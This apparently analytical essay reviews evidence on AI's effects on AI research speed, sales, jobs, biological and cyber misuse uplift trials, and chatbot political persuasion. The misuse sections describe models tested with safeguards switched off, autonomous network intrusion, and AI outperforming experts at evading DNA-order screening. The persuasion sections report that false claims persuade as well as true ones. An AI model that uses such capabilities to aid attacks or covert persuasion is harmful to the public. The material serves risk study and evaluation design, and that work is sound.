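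Outside evidence on Anthropic's progress is broadly consistent with Kwa's calculation. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on internal data and staff interviews. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving at about twice their previous pace on well-defined tasks. METR tentatively attributes 80 per cent of this acceleration to AI. The estimated pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous one depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included. Readers can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

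OpenAI's figures also suggest that activity is growing faster than results. By mid-August, its research staff used 3.1 workdays of agents' time for every workday of their own. Experiments per researcher reached a record, but the company had also acquired much more computing power. It expected bottlenecks to make overall progress lag behind such measures. A pseudonymous forum user, Grendel1209 (2026), in *Grendel1209's Shortform*, reads the newer charts in OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published in November, as showing roughly eight times as much code per contributor, while experiments per researcher had nearly levelled off. A shortage of computing power could explain this, but researchers may also be running larger or better-chosen experiments.

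The agents' abilities are uneven too. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for running models. If a project needs both, people still have to do most of the complex coding, which limits how fast the project can go.

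None of these reports has a control group, and each company chose what to measure and publish. They are most useful for comparing a company's activity with its progress, and in each case activity seems to have grown much more.

### New sales or sales taken from rivals

A firm that produces or sells more may do so at other firms' expense. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* reports seven experiments on a large online retail platform between September 2023 and June 2024. In the five with detailed data, the effect on sales ranged from nothing to 16.3 per cent. The largest gain came from a chatbot that answered customers' questions before they bought, compared with a control group that had no live help. AI-written product descriptions and better handling of search queries each added about 2 to 3 per cent, and AI-written advertising had no detectable effect. Four of the uses together brought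 in about $5 more per customer per year.

To see what this means for the industry, suppose two identical platforms each sell $100 million of goods, and only one has the chatbot. Its sales rise by $16.3 million. If customers would otherwise have spent all of that on things outside online retail, the rival loses nothing, and the industry grows by the full amount. If they would have bought from the rival, its sales fall by $16.3 million, and the industry doesn't grow at all. When both platforms have the chatbot, the effect on each one's sales is

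share of extra sales that is new × 16.3%

If half of the extra sales were new spending, each platform would gain about 8 per cent, and if none were, both would be back at $100 million. An experiment on one platform shows a 16.3 per cent gain in every case, because it records what customers spend there but not what they stop spending elsewhere.

Other results only hint at which case is closer to the truth. Sales rose mainly because more visitors bought something, not because buyers spent more. Less experienced customers responded most. Without help, some of them might have given up, which would make their purchases new, but they could also have bought from another shop. Tracking the same customers' total spending would help settle this.

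One of the seven experiments randomised products instead of customers, so interference was also possible within the platform. A product with better AI-written text can take sales from similar products without it, just as competing Airbnb listings took bookings from each other.

Diverted sales can still benefit customers. If a chatbot helps someone find a coat that fits, she is better off even if she would otherwise have bought one from another retailer. Returns and ratings did not get worse in the experiments, so there is no sign that AI led people to buy things they regretted. Universal adoption could therefore be worthwhile even if retailers' sales stayed the same, although each retailer would have to pay for the AI to avoid losing sales to competitors.

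### Wages, and jobs that never open

If AI greatly raised workers' output, it should eventually change their pay, hours or the number of jobs. Early studies found little sign of this. Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed Danish workers and found that 41 per cent of those in the occupations most exposed to AI had used ChatGPT at work by the end of 2023. Dillon and colleagues report that Humlum and Vestergaard's 2025 follow-up study found no measurable effect on earnings or hours.

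More recent data for software firms point the same way. Chen and Stratton found no significant change in employment after firms adopted AI agents. They can rule out a fall in total employment of more than 2.9 per cent. The estimate for engineers is much less precise, and its margin of error includes a loss of one engineering job in eight.

Counting a firm's entire workforce can reveal a fall in employment that following individual workers would miss. Suppose a firm of 100 people normally replaces the ten who leave each year. With AI, the remaining staff can cover two of the vacancies, so the firm fills only eight. Employment falls by 2 per cent, but nobody has been dismissed. A trial that gave AI to half the staff would find no job losses in either group, because the two people who missed out, perhaps recent graduates, never worked there.

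Chen and Stratton would count those two missing jobs, but they would miss some other losses. A firm that hasn't adopted AI may stop hiring because it expects to need fewer people soon, or because it has lost customers to a firm that has. Employment then falls at the comparison firms too, so comparing them with adopters understates the loss. Wage comparisons have the same problem, as with the translators, because a fall in the going rate affects users and non-users alike.

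### Why are the measured effects so small?

Economists have several explanations for the contrast between large gains on individual tasks and weak effects on firms and labour markets. One is that most people had hardly begun to use AI, which explains much of the early results. A saving of 1.3 hours on email is about 3 per cent of a 40-hour week. A survey by Blandin, Bick and Deming, cited by Dillon and colleagues, found that 24 per cent of American workers used generative AI at work in August 2024. If each of them saved 3 per cent of their time, the total would be less than 1 per cent of all working hours, and some of that time would not go into extra work. Such a small gain would be unlikely to show clearly in national data on wages or jobs.

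Slow adoption is a weaker explanation for what happened at the software firms, because they had already bought the tools, though some of their engineers may not have used them. It hardly applies to AI companies.

Another explanation is that the gains are real but the statistics miss them. Measures of output can err in either direction. Lines of code exaggerate the gain when AI writes longer code, while counts of finished tasks would miss an improvement in quality. Chen and Stratton's check on the size of tasks makes a large hidden gain less likely, but it would not detect software that works better. Errors in measuring output also couldn't explain why employment didn't change, since employees are comparatively easy to count.

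A third explanation is that firms have not yet reorganised their work around AI. The clogged reviews and unchanged meetings both fit this. So does Dillon and colleagues' finding that people's employer predicted their use of Copilot better than their earlier work habits did. Workers with access used it in 6 per cent of weeks at the lowest-use firm and 75 per cent at the highest-use firm. But researchers could blame almost any disappointing result on reorganisation that hasn't happened yet. To support the explanation, they would need to show that output rises in firms that change how they work, for example by automating reviews, but not in firms that only buy the same tools.

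In software, the best-supported explanation is bottlenecks that firms have not yet removed. For office work in general, the available trials tested early tools that people used only some of the time, which may be enough to explain the result. Better models could change both results, but by Amdahl's law, large gains in software would require AI to speed up design, review and testing as well as coding.

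## What do uplift trials say about misuse when attackers and defenders all have AI?

Attackers and defenders try to create bottlenecks for each other, whereas colleagues usually want to remove them. A misuse trial normally covers only the attacker's side. Researchers recruit people with little training, give some of them an AI system, and ask everyone to attempt a harmless task that needs some of the same skills as a dangerous one. Nobody tries to stop the participants, and the researchers choose how many people attempt the task.

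### What the biology trials found

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, report the largest laboratory trial. For eight weeks, 153 novices worked alone with safe materials on tasks that together simulated making a virus. All had the internet, and about half also had the leading models of mid-2025 with misuse filters switched off. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent).

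So few people finished that we can conclude little from this result. The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. After seeing how few people had finished, they decided to pool the results of all the tasks, and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also got further through nearly every stage of the work.

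AI helped much more with work on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult biology problems and up to 13 hours for the longest ones. AI raised their accuracy by a factor of 4.16 (2.63 to 6.87) compared with using the internet alone. The models alone often did better than the novices using them. A review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), suggests that uplift may be substantially greater for digital analysis than for laboratory work.

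An Amazon study, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), tested planning by having 527 non-experts write plans for hypothetical attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Experts rated the plans without knowing who had used AI. The researchers called uplift "material" only if it was statistically significant and at least a tenth of the rating scale, both for people who wrote a new plan with AI and for people who used AI to revise an old one. Only the radiological plans met this standard.

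*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, December 2025) reports the smallest of these studies, a pilot with ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory. The researchers kept participants apart because they had in mind an attacker who works alone. They also raise the question of how AI affects groups, which the other studies leave open. They note that this effect matters too, and that measuring it would require a different design.

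| Trial | Participants | Task | Result with AI, compared with internet only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta and colleagues | 527, about 140 of them in biology | written plans | no material uplift in biology |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 | laboratory work | 5.2% finished, against 6.6% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 | computer-based problems | 4.16 times the accuracy |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | 10 | laboratory work | 3 of 5 made the product, against 2 of 5 |

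Both laboratory trials used models that are now well out of date. According to WDBO, an American broadcaster, Anthropic said in September 2026 that its 2025 models had been far too weak to give a sophisticated user meaningful help with dangerous research, but that the evidence for its current models was "no longer certain".

The comparison group is changing too. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) cites a definition that measures AI against "status quo tools", which increasingly include AI. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which the developer, Reflection, compared novices using its new model with novices using an existing one, Kimi K3. Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material help, but this comparison can't establish that, because both groups might do far better than people without AI. The comparison can only help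 show how much one more model adds when attackers already have another.

### From one person's success to harm in society

Trials like these influence estimates of danger to the public. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 77 forecasters and specialists about the 153-person trial. On average they had expected 27 per cent of people with AI to finish, about five times the actual share. The result led several to lower their estimates of current risk somewhat, according to a METR post (2026) by one of the trial's researchers.

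But a person's chance of success is only one of four quantities that determine harm:

harm = number of attempts × chance of success × chance of not being stopped × damage per completed attack

Here "success" means that the attack would work if nobody intervened. An uplift trial estimates how AI changes the chance of success, or some part of that chance, and holds the other three quantities fixed or leaves them out.

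Suppose there are 1,000 attempted attacks a year, and 1 per cent would succeed if nobody stopped them. Defenders stop half of those, so five succeed. AI then doubles the share that would otherwise succeed to 2 per cent, while defenders use AI to raise the share they stop from 50 to 75 per cent.

| | Attempts | Would work | Share stopped | Completed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has AI | 1,000 | 10 | 50% | 5 |
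| Only attackers have AI | 1,000 | 20 | 50% | 10 |
| Both sides have AI | 1,000 | 20 | 75% | 5 |
| Both have AI, and attempts triple | 3,000 | 60 | 75% | 15 |

A trial would correctly find that AI doubles the chance of success. But when both sides have AI, the number of completed attacks per attempt stays the same, since 2 per cent × 25 per cent equals 1 per cent × 50 per cent. If attempts also triple and each attack does as much damage as before, total harm triples. The trial result therefore overstates the change in harm per attempt and understates the change in total harm.

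A comparison of attackers with and without AI would not show any of this. Once defenders have improved, an attacker without AI completes 0.25 per cent of her attempts (25 per cent of 1 per cent), and one with AI completes 0.5 per cent. The attacker with AI is still twice as successful, just as translators with AI earned 20 per cent more than those without it, whatever happened to the price.

If attackers made three times as many attempts and each was twice as likely to work, defenders would have to cut the share of working attacks that get through from 50 to about 8 per cent to keep total harm at its original level. Small changes matter even more where defence is already strong. Harm doubles if the share of working attacks that defenders stop falls from 99 to 98 per cent.

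### Averages mislead when a few people do most of the harm

The formula above treats all attackers as alike. Suppose that 990 of 1,000 would-be attackers are novices, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of success, and ten are skilled, each with a 1 in 100 chance. AI makes the novices ten times as likely to succeed and the skilled attackers three times as likely. The expected number of successes rises by 0.09 among the novices and by 0.2 among the skilled, so the skilled 1 per cent account for more than two-thirds of the increase. A trial of novices alone would find the larger relative uplift but miss most of the increase in expected successes.

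There is little direct evidence about AI's effect on experts. METR's post describes trials of expert teams as essential but much harder to run, because experts are hard to recruit and success in novel research is hard to score. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* argues that AI agents let a wider range of people use specialised biological tools and let experts test far more designs.

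Even among novices, an average can hide the few people whom AI enables to succeed. If AI gave one person in a hundred an ability that nobody has without it, a group of 77, the size of the AI group in Hong and colleagues' trial, would have a 54 per cent chance of including at least one such person. If it gave one person in a thousand that ability, the chance would be 7 per cent. A single success would not make the difference between the groups statistically significant. Romero-Severson and colleagues therefore think that uplift studies should describe in detail how people use AI and where they fail, instead of relying on significance tests. To detect uplift that leads to success about 1 per cent of the time, they suggest giving AI to at least 100 people, but even 100 would give only a 63 per cent chance of seeing at least one case.

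Damage can be just as uneven. If 99 attacks cost £1 million each and one costs £1 billion, the largest attack causes 91 per cent of the damage. A defence that stops half of the small attacks and misses the large one reduces total damage by less than 5 per cent, although it looks effective in a count of incidents.

### Why defence may lag more in biology

In the example, defenders improved as soon as attackers did. Suppose instead that attackers complete ten attacks a year, rather than five, until defence catches up. A one-month delay would add less than half an attack on average, while a three-year delay would add 15, even though the yearly figure returns to five in both cases.

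Software companies can send a repair to millions of machines over the internet, often within days of writing it. A new vaccine has to be tested for safety, manufactured, and given to people one at a time. Defenders can also practise by attacking their own computer systems, but nobody can safely test a country's response by releasing a dangerous disease. So AI that discovers a treatment quickly may not shorten the total delay by much.

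Physical work slows biological attackers as well. A person who gets good advice from a chatbot still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and each gives suppliers and police a chance to notice. Epoch AI, a research group, points out that many risk evaluations leave out such physical bottlenecks. But AI could weaken some of these barriers. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, AI agents have outperformed the median expert on tests that included evading DNA-order screening. The case for a longer lag in biology is therefore stronger for the period after an attack has begun than for the period when defenders could still prevent it.

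### Cybersecurity, where both sides already have AI

On 1 December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, which reports that the two OpenAI models broke into AISI's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. The network had stronger security than AISI's earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in. In April, the first model to get all the way through an older, weakly defended network did so in only three of ten attempts, according to AISI.

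AISI tested what a model can do alone, so there was no control group of people without AI. No security team was watching, and a setup error gave the models a head start, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards against hacking. In terms of the formula, AISI measured the chance of success against almost no defence. The test also provides evidence about the number of attempts, because GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took about five hours and cost an estimated $50. At that price, an attacker who fails can afford to try many more networks.

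Defenders outside the laboratory use AI too. Richard Horne, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said in November 2026 that AI lets people find and fix software flaws "faster than ever" (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand in a month.

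A surge in known flaws can be dangerous even if attackers exploit only a small and constant share of them. If they exploit 1 per cent, and the number of known flaws rises from 50,000 to 100,000 a year, the number exploited rises from 500 to 1,000. The number of exploited flaws still wouldn't measure harm, because attackers may use one flaw against a single company and another against thousands.

Finding a software flaw protects people only after someone fixes it and users install the fix. Large companies can fix flaws quickly, but smaller software projects may not keep up. If AI finds 5,000 flaws in programs whose maintainers have time to fix only 200, the other 4,800 stay open to any attacker who finds them. AI would then have sped up finding flaws more than fixing them, as with the programmers whose extra code waited for review.

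The evidence on attacks changed during the autumn. In September, software makers were issuing fixes at record rates, but attacks had not risen comparably (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). Martin reported in early November that experts had still not seen exploitation rise in line with the number of flaws, but that Horne had warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents. Three weeks later, the NCSC said it had seen a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

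The NCSC said that attackers were exploiting old weaknesses, and that the tools their AI agents used gave them no capability that a typical attacker lacked, but that the speed, scale, persistence and cost of attacks had changed. A trial that asked whether AI lets people carry out an attack they couldn't otherwise manage might therefore find almost no uplift, even as the number of attempts rises. But the NCSC's statement doesn't show how much total harm has grown, since some of these attackers would have attacked without AI.

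### Do trials overstate or understate the danger?

Those who think trials overstate the danger can point to the obstacles a capable person would still face in completing an attack. Hong and colleagues gave participants a fully equipped laboratory and did not require them to obtain materials. Gupta and colleagues went further than most by asking security experts to estimate the chance that the authorities would interrupt each plan. But the experts rated one hypothetical attacker at a time, so their ratings don't measure how police or suppliers would change their methods if many attackers had AI. Defenders are also starting to adopt AI. *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes how the British government is testing frontier models for its own cyber defence.

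There are equally good reasons to think trials understate the danger. Researchers decide how many people make an attempt, so a trial cannot show whether more people would try if the tools were cheap and easy to use. According to METR's post, participants may also be slow to learn how to use AI well, and outsiders may need months to build the tools that make a model most useful. Once someone builds such a tool, others can use it without having the skill to build it. The attackers in the NCSC's account did this with shared hacking software, originally written for testing defences, and cheap AI models that anyone can download.

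Trials usually prevent participants from sharing what they find. Hong and colleagues blocked email and messaging, which was sensible for measuring individual uplift but removed a spillover that would exist in the world. Suppose 5 per cent of people can solve a problem without AI and 7 per cent with it, and that people work in groups of ten in which anyone who finds the solution passes it on. Then 40 per cent of people end up with the solution without AI and 52 per cent with it. Sharing raises the uplift from 2 percentage points to nearly 12, although the ratio of success rates with and without AI falls from 1.4 to 1.3. But in a team that already includes the right expert, AI may add less than it would for a person working alone. Researchers therefore can't work out the uplift to groups from a trial of isolated individuals.

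In cybersecurity, leaving extra attack attempts out of a trial now looks at least as serious as leaving out defence. Attackers have cheap tools that they can run repeatedly, while many organisations have yet to fix well-known weaknesses. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argues that defenders can't use AI as freely as attackers can. One likely reason is that a company has more to lose than a criminal if an AI agent makes a mistake on its systems. But no source measures all four quantities over the same period, so the net effect on harm is unknown. The effect is even less certain in biology, which has no comparable counts of attempts or of attacks that defenders stopped.

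Defenders may also get a temporary lead. In July, AISI found that the best downloadable models matched the hacking abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. If this gap persists, defenders with early access to a closed model have some months to repair flaws before attackers can download something equally capable. The finding predates the most recent models, and AISI cautions that it doesn't predict whether downloadable models will match newer advances.

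### Why a safety decision may still rest on individual uplift

Developers and governments increasingly cite uplift trials when deciding whether to release a model, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). This can be reasonable even though the trials don't measure harm to society. A developer controls who can use its model and what the model refuses to do, but it doesn't control hospitals, police forces or other companies' security. It can also test its model before release, but it can observe the public's response only afterwards.

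Relying on future defence is also risky. In the example with 1,000 attempts, a developer that expects defenders to stop 75 per cent of working attacks will predict no increase in harm. If defenders still stop only 50 per cent, completed attacks double. Where one attack could kill many people, it makes sense to impose restrictions before defence improves and relax them later if it does.

Some companies' rules already work this way. OpenAI defines its "Critical" level of cyber risk by what a model can do against well-protected systems, without estimating how many attacks would follow. One of Anthropic's thresholds for weapons concerns the help that a model gives its user. It used to cover AI that could "significantly help" dangerous people and now covers AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats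 with its bioweapon filters off*.

A developer may not be able to wait even for good evidence of individual uplift. The 153-person trial took four people more than a year to prepare and run, and four leading models came out while it was under way. METR's post therefore recommends that companies build safeguards before a trial shows they need them. Releasing a model first and testing it later may be tolerable if the company hosts the model, because the company can still tighten the safeguards, but nobody can recall a model that people have downloaded.

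A finding of low uplift is a weaker basis for a decision than a finding of high uplift. A model that doesn't improve anyone's chance of success can still raise total harm by reducing the effort each attempt takes, as the NCSC's account suggests. A finding of high uplift gives a developer a specific problem to fix. After Gupta and colleagues found material uplift in the radiological plans, Amazon changed the model's training and its content filters, and in a repeat of the test the model no longer exceeded the thresholds.

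## Do the effects of single AI conversations add up to changes in public opinion?

Rival political campaigns try to undo each other's work, but a persuasion trial usually includes only one side. In the standard experiment, participants rate their agreement with a statement, have a text conversation with a chatbot that argues for it, and then rate their agreement again. A control group chats with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The difference between the groups is the effect of one conversation on people who have just had it and haven't heard the other side's reply. The effect on public opinion also depends on how many people would have such a conversation, whether they pass on their new views, how long the effect lasts, and what opponents tell them.

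### AI against debaters, canvassers and campaign ads

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the experiments on British policy questions, AI moved people about 13 points further than the control chat on a 100-point scale. Randomly recruited laypeople moved them 4.7 points, professional canvassers 6.9, the best performers from a persuasion tournament 7.2, and elite competitive debaters 8.3. After practising against the AI, the debaters moved people 9.7 points, but the improvement was not statistically significant.

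The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it provides. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones.

AI also outperforms campaign advertising among people who pay attention to both. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models from 2025 on 19,145 participants and measured how many came to support a policy. Chatbots raised support for giving undocumented immigrants cheaper college tuition by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a short campaign video. In a second experiment, the average effect across two issues was 18.7 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 15.6 for GPT-5, 14.7 for Gemini 3 and 11.8 for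 Grok 4. The researchers measured attitudes only immediately after the conversation. Newer models have since replaced most of those tested.

The gain to a campaign also depends on what the AI conversation replaces. If a voter would otherwise have talked to a canvasser, switching to AI adds about 6 points, not 13. Similarly, Hackenburg and colleagues found that people gave more of a £1 bonus to Save the Children when persuaded by AI than when persuaded by canvassers, but the trial doesn't show whether that money would otherwise have gone to other charities.

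### Most of the effect fades

When Hackenburg and colleagues resurveyed participants in the policy experiments five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero. Neither AI nor canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision after four and a half months.

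Other experiments also found that much of the effect disappears within weeks. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* describes a 2024 trial with over 2,300 Americans. A chatbot arguing for Donald Trump moved Kamala Harris's supporters almost four points towards him, and one arguing for Harris moved Trump's supporters about 2.3 points towards her. The conversations seldom changed how people planned to vote. According to *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on this research, about a third of the effect remained a month later.

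Fading limits how much repeated conversations can achieve. Suppose a voter talks to a campaign's chatbot every month, each conversation moves her 5 points, and a third of any shift survives each month. Her total shift just after a conversation then approaches

5 + 5/3 + 5/9 + … = 7.5 points

After a year of monthly conversations, she would be 7.5 points from where she started, not 60. But part of the effect may last much longer. Hackenburg and colleagues found that 14 per cent of the effect remained after five to ten months. If that share of each shift never faded, twelve conversations would leave a permanent shift of about 8 points.

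No trial has settled which pattern is closer to the truth, and doing so would be hard. *Dynamic Persuasion* (Baum, Berinsky and colleagues, 2025) studied articles and video clips from partisan media and found that the effect of one exposure can last up to a week. It concluded that an experiment would need an unrealistic number of participants to detect the cumulative effect of several exposures.

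### Getting people to listen

Participants in a trial are paid to have the conversation, but a campaign has to find people willing to have it. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) therefore combines the cost of exposing someone to a message with the message's effect on people who are exposed. In the paper's experiment, a chatbot and a human advocate's video each raised support for an immigration policy by about 13 percentage points at first, and about 5 points of that increase remained a month later.

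To estimate the cost of exposure, they recruited people to talk to a chatbot through ads on Meta's platforms, with and without a $1 payment, and also priced recruitment through Prolific, an online survey panel. They then divided the cost per person by the lasting effect:

| Method | Cost per person reached | Assumed lasting effect | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video advertisement | $0.05 | 0.05 points | $100 |
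| Chatbot, unpaid users from Meta | $3.68 | 5 points | $74 |
| Chatbot, paid users from Meta | $2.64 | 5 points | $53 |
| Chatbot, survey panel | $2.39 | 5 points | $48 |

Chatbots look cheaper than the video here only because the table assumes that a chatbot keeps its full effect outside the survey, while the video keeps just 1 per cent. Chen and colleagues asked 12 experts how much of a video's effect would remain when people saw it as an ordinary online ad, and 1 per cent was the lowest answer. The median was 14 per cent. With that figure, the video's lasting effect is 0.7 points and its cost per persuaded voter is about $7, far below the chatbot's.

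The researchers acknowledge that they may overstate the chatbot's effect. Their assumptions are reasonable for avoiding an underestimate of the risk, but they don't establish that chatbots are the cheaper way to win votes. The better models of late 2025 wouldn't change this much. If their lasting effect were 1.5 times a video's, in line with the 20.3 and 13.5 points above, the chatbot's cost per vote would fall by only a third.

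Recruiting enough people is also difficult. The Meta ad that offered payment reached 8,253 people and led to 73 conversations in which the user wrote at least two messages. If 130 million American adults saw the ad and responded at the same rate, there would be about 1.1 million such conversations. An effect of 5 points on the people who talked to the chatbot would then produce about 57,000 votes, which is an effect of only 0.04 points on everyone who saw the ad.

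*For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that audience size generally varies much more than persuasiveness does. Widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, but the most persuasive messages are rarely tens of times as persuasive as average ones. A campaign would therefore usually gain more from a larger audience than from a more persuasive chatbot.

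### When both campaigns use AI

Suppose a conversation moves people 5 points, and one campaign reaches 10 per cent of voters while its rival reaches 6 per cent. If the effects simply add, average opinion moves towards the larger campaign by

5 × 0.10 − 5 × 0.06 = 0.2 points

A trial of either chatbot would correctly find an effect of 5 points, even if both campaigns reached 10 per cent of voters and average opinion didn't change.

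The effects may not simply add, so the table shows how the result changes under other assumptions. In the rows where only the first conversation counts, each campaign picks its voters independently of the other, so 0.6 per cent of voters talk to both chatbots.

| Assumption | Larger campaign's effect | Smaller campaign's effect | Net shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effects simply add | +0.50 | −0.30 | +0.20 |
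| Only the first conversation counts, and the larger campaign goes first | +0.50 | −0.27 | +0.23 |
| Only the first conversation counts, and the smaller campaign goes first | +0.47 | −0.30 | +0.17 |
| Each conversation also moves two friends by 1 point | +0.70 | −0.42 | +0.28 |
| Only the smaller campaign's arguments spread to two friends | +0.50 | −0.42 | +0.08 |
| The larger campaign's effect has faded to 14 per cent by election day | +0.07 | −0.30 | −0.23 |

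The order of the conversations hardly matters here because so few voters have both. It matters much more when both campaigns reach most voters. If one reached 80 per cent and the other 60 per cent, adding their effects would give a net shift of 1 point towards the larger campaign. If only each voter's first conversation had an effect, the net shift would be 3.4 points towards the larger campaign if it went first, but 1.4 points towards its rival if the rival went first.

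Few experiments seem to have had opposing AI persuaders address the same person, so there is little evidence on which of these assumptions is right. One of the closest is *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025), in which one AI agent encouraged an activity and another argued against it in the same conversation with a participant. But the researchers designed it to study conformity, not competition between campaigns. A direct test would give some people one side's chatbot, some the other side's, some both in random order, and some neither.

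If both campaigns reach the same number of people, the difference between their chatbots matters more than the effect of either one. On the minimum wage, Chen and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved 16.7 per cent of people and Grok 4 moved 10.7 per cent. A campaign using Claude would then gain 6 percentage points, rather than 16.7, over a rival using Grok among the people it reached.

As in the hiring example, neither side can safely give up AI, so both may spend heavily on it even when their efforts cancel out. Spending on AI-made advertisements in the 2026 US midterm elections is therefore evidence that campaigns used AI, but not that it changed any votes.

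### Will people learn to resist?

People may become more wary as AI persuasion becomes common. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) ran two experiments with 3,208 Americans to test a short warning that chatbots can make mistakes, that people can instruct them to persuade, and that they may present information selectively. The warning reduced attitude change by 48 per cent (37 to 60). Some participants also learned which position the chatbot would argue for, but this didn't measurably increase their resistance.

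If every voter became this cautious, the net shift in the example would fall from 0.2 to about 0.1 points. If only the larger campaign's audience became this cautious, that campaign's effect would fall to 0.26 points, slightly less than its rival's 0.30. A trial on people who have not yet learned to be cautious could therefore overstate the effect of widespread AI persuasion, and might even show the wrong campaign having the larger effect.

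However, participants read the warning immediately before the conversation. It might have less effect on someone who saw it months earlier, and people who learn caution from experience may react differently. The warning did not significantly reduce participants' general trust in AI, which suggests that it didn't simply make them distrust everything a chatbot told them. But the experiments did not test whether it also made them resist accurate, helpful advice.

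Knowing that the persuader is an AI seems to matter much less than knowing that it may have a motive. Chen and colleagues found no significant difference between a chatbot that identified itself as an AI and one that claimed to be human. Disclosing a motive doesn't always make much difference, though. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), a study of AI shopping assistants, researchers told participants that the chatbot would promote some products and labelled those products "Sponsored". This reduced the share who chose a sponsored product only slightly, to 55.5 per cent. Shoppers may care less about a seller's motives if they like the product, so neither result is a safe guide to other settings.

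### Do persuaded people persuade others?

Participants may repeat a chatbot's arguments to friends and family, a spillover that an ordinary trial doesn't measure. Sinclair, McConnell and Green (2012), in *Detecting Spillover Effects*, offer a design for measuring such spillovers. Before a 2009 special election in Chicago, they sent mailings that used social pressure to get people to vote. They randomly varied whether a person got a mailing, whether others in the household did, and what share of the neighbourhood did. This extended two-stage randomization to households within neighbourhoods.

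A study of reminders to vote found some evidence of spillovers within households but none between households. If AI persuasion worked in the same way, counting only the people who talk to a chatbot would miss its effect on the people they live with but little else. Political arguments may spread further than a reminder to vote, though, because people can repeat them at work or online.

Researchers could copy this design by offering a chatbot conversation to neither, one or both members of two-person households, while varying the share of households in each neighbourhood that get an offer. They would survey everyone, including people who got no offer. To measure spillovers within households, they would take the people who got no offer and compare those whose housemate got one with those in similar neighbourhoods whose housemate did not. Comparing neighbourhoods with different shares would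 show whether arguments spread beyond the household.

The main weakness is again that the groups have to be separate. EGAP's guide *10 Things to Know About Spillovers* notes that best friends may live on opposite sides of the postal-code boundaries used in Chicago, and that colleagues may influence one another more than neighbours do. For AI persuasion, researchers could also ask participants whom they discuss politics with and randomize within those networks.

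### When a whole group gets the same advice

Persuasion can have a much larger total effect than would be expected from the change in each person. Møller, Galdeman and colleagues (2026), in *AI Persuasive Framing in Collective Dilemmas*, studied this with 1,283 people in 307 games. Players, usually in groups of five, received 10 tokens in each of five rounds and decided how many to contribute to protect the group from a flood. If contributions averaged at least 6 tokens per player, everyone kept the rest of their tokens. If not, there was an 80 per cent chance that everyone lost them.

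In some games, an AI assistant urged every player to contribute more, and in others it urged them all to contribute less. Some assistants also adapted their arguments to how cooperative or self-interested each player was.

| Advice to the whole group | Average contribution | Rounds in which the group succeeded, out of 5 | Average bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.30 | 3.75 | $0.68 |
| Cooperative | 6.62 | 4.29 | $0.72 |
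| Cooperative, personalized | 6.57 | 4.20 | $0.71 |
| Selfish | 5.62 | 2.54 | $0.54 |
| Selfish, personalized | 5.41 | 2.04 | $0.49 |

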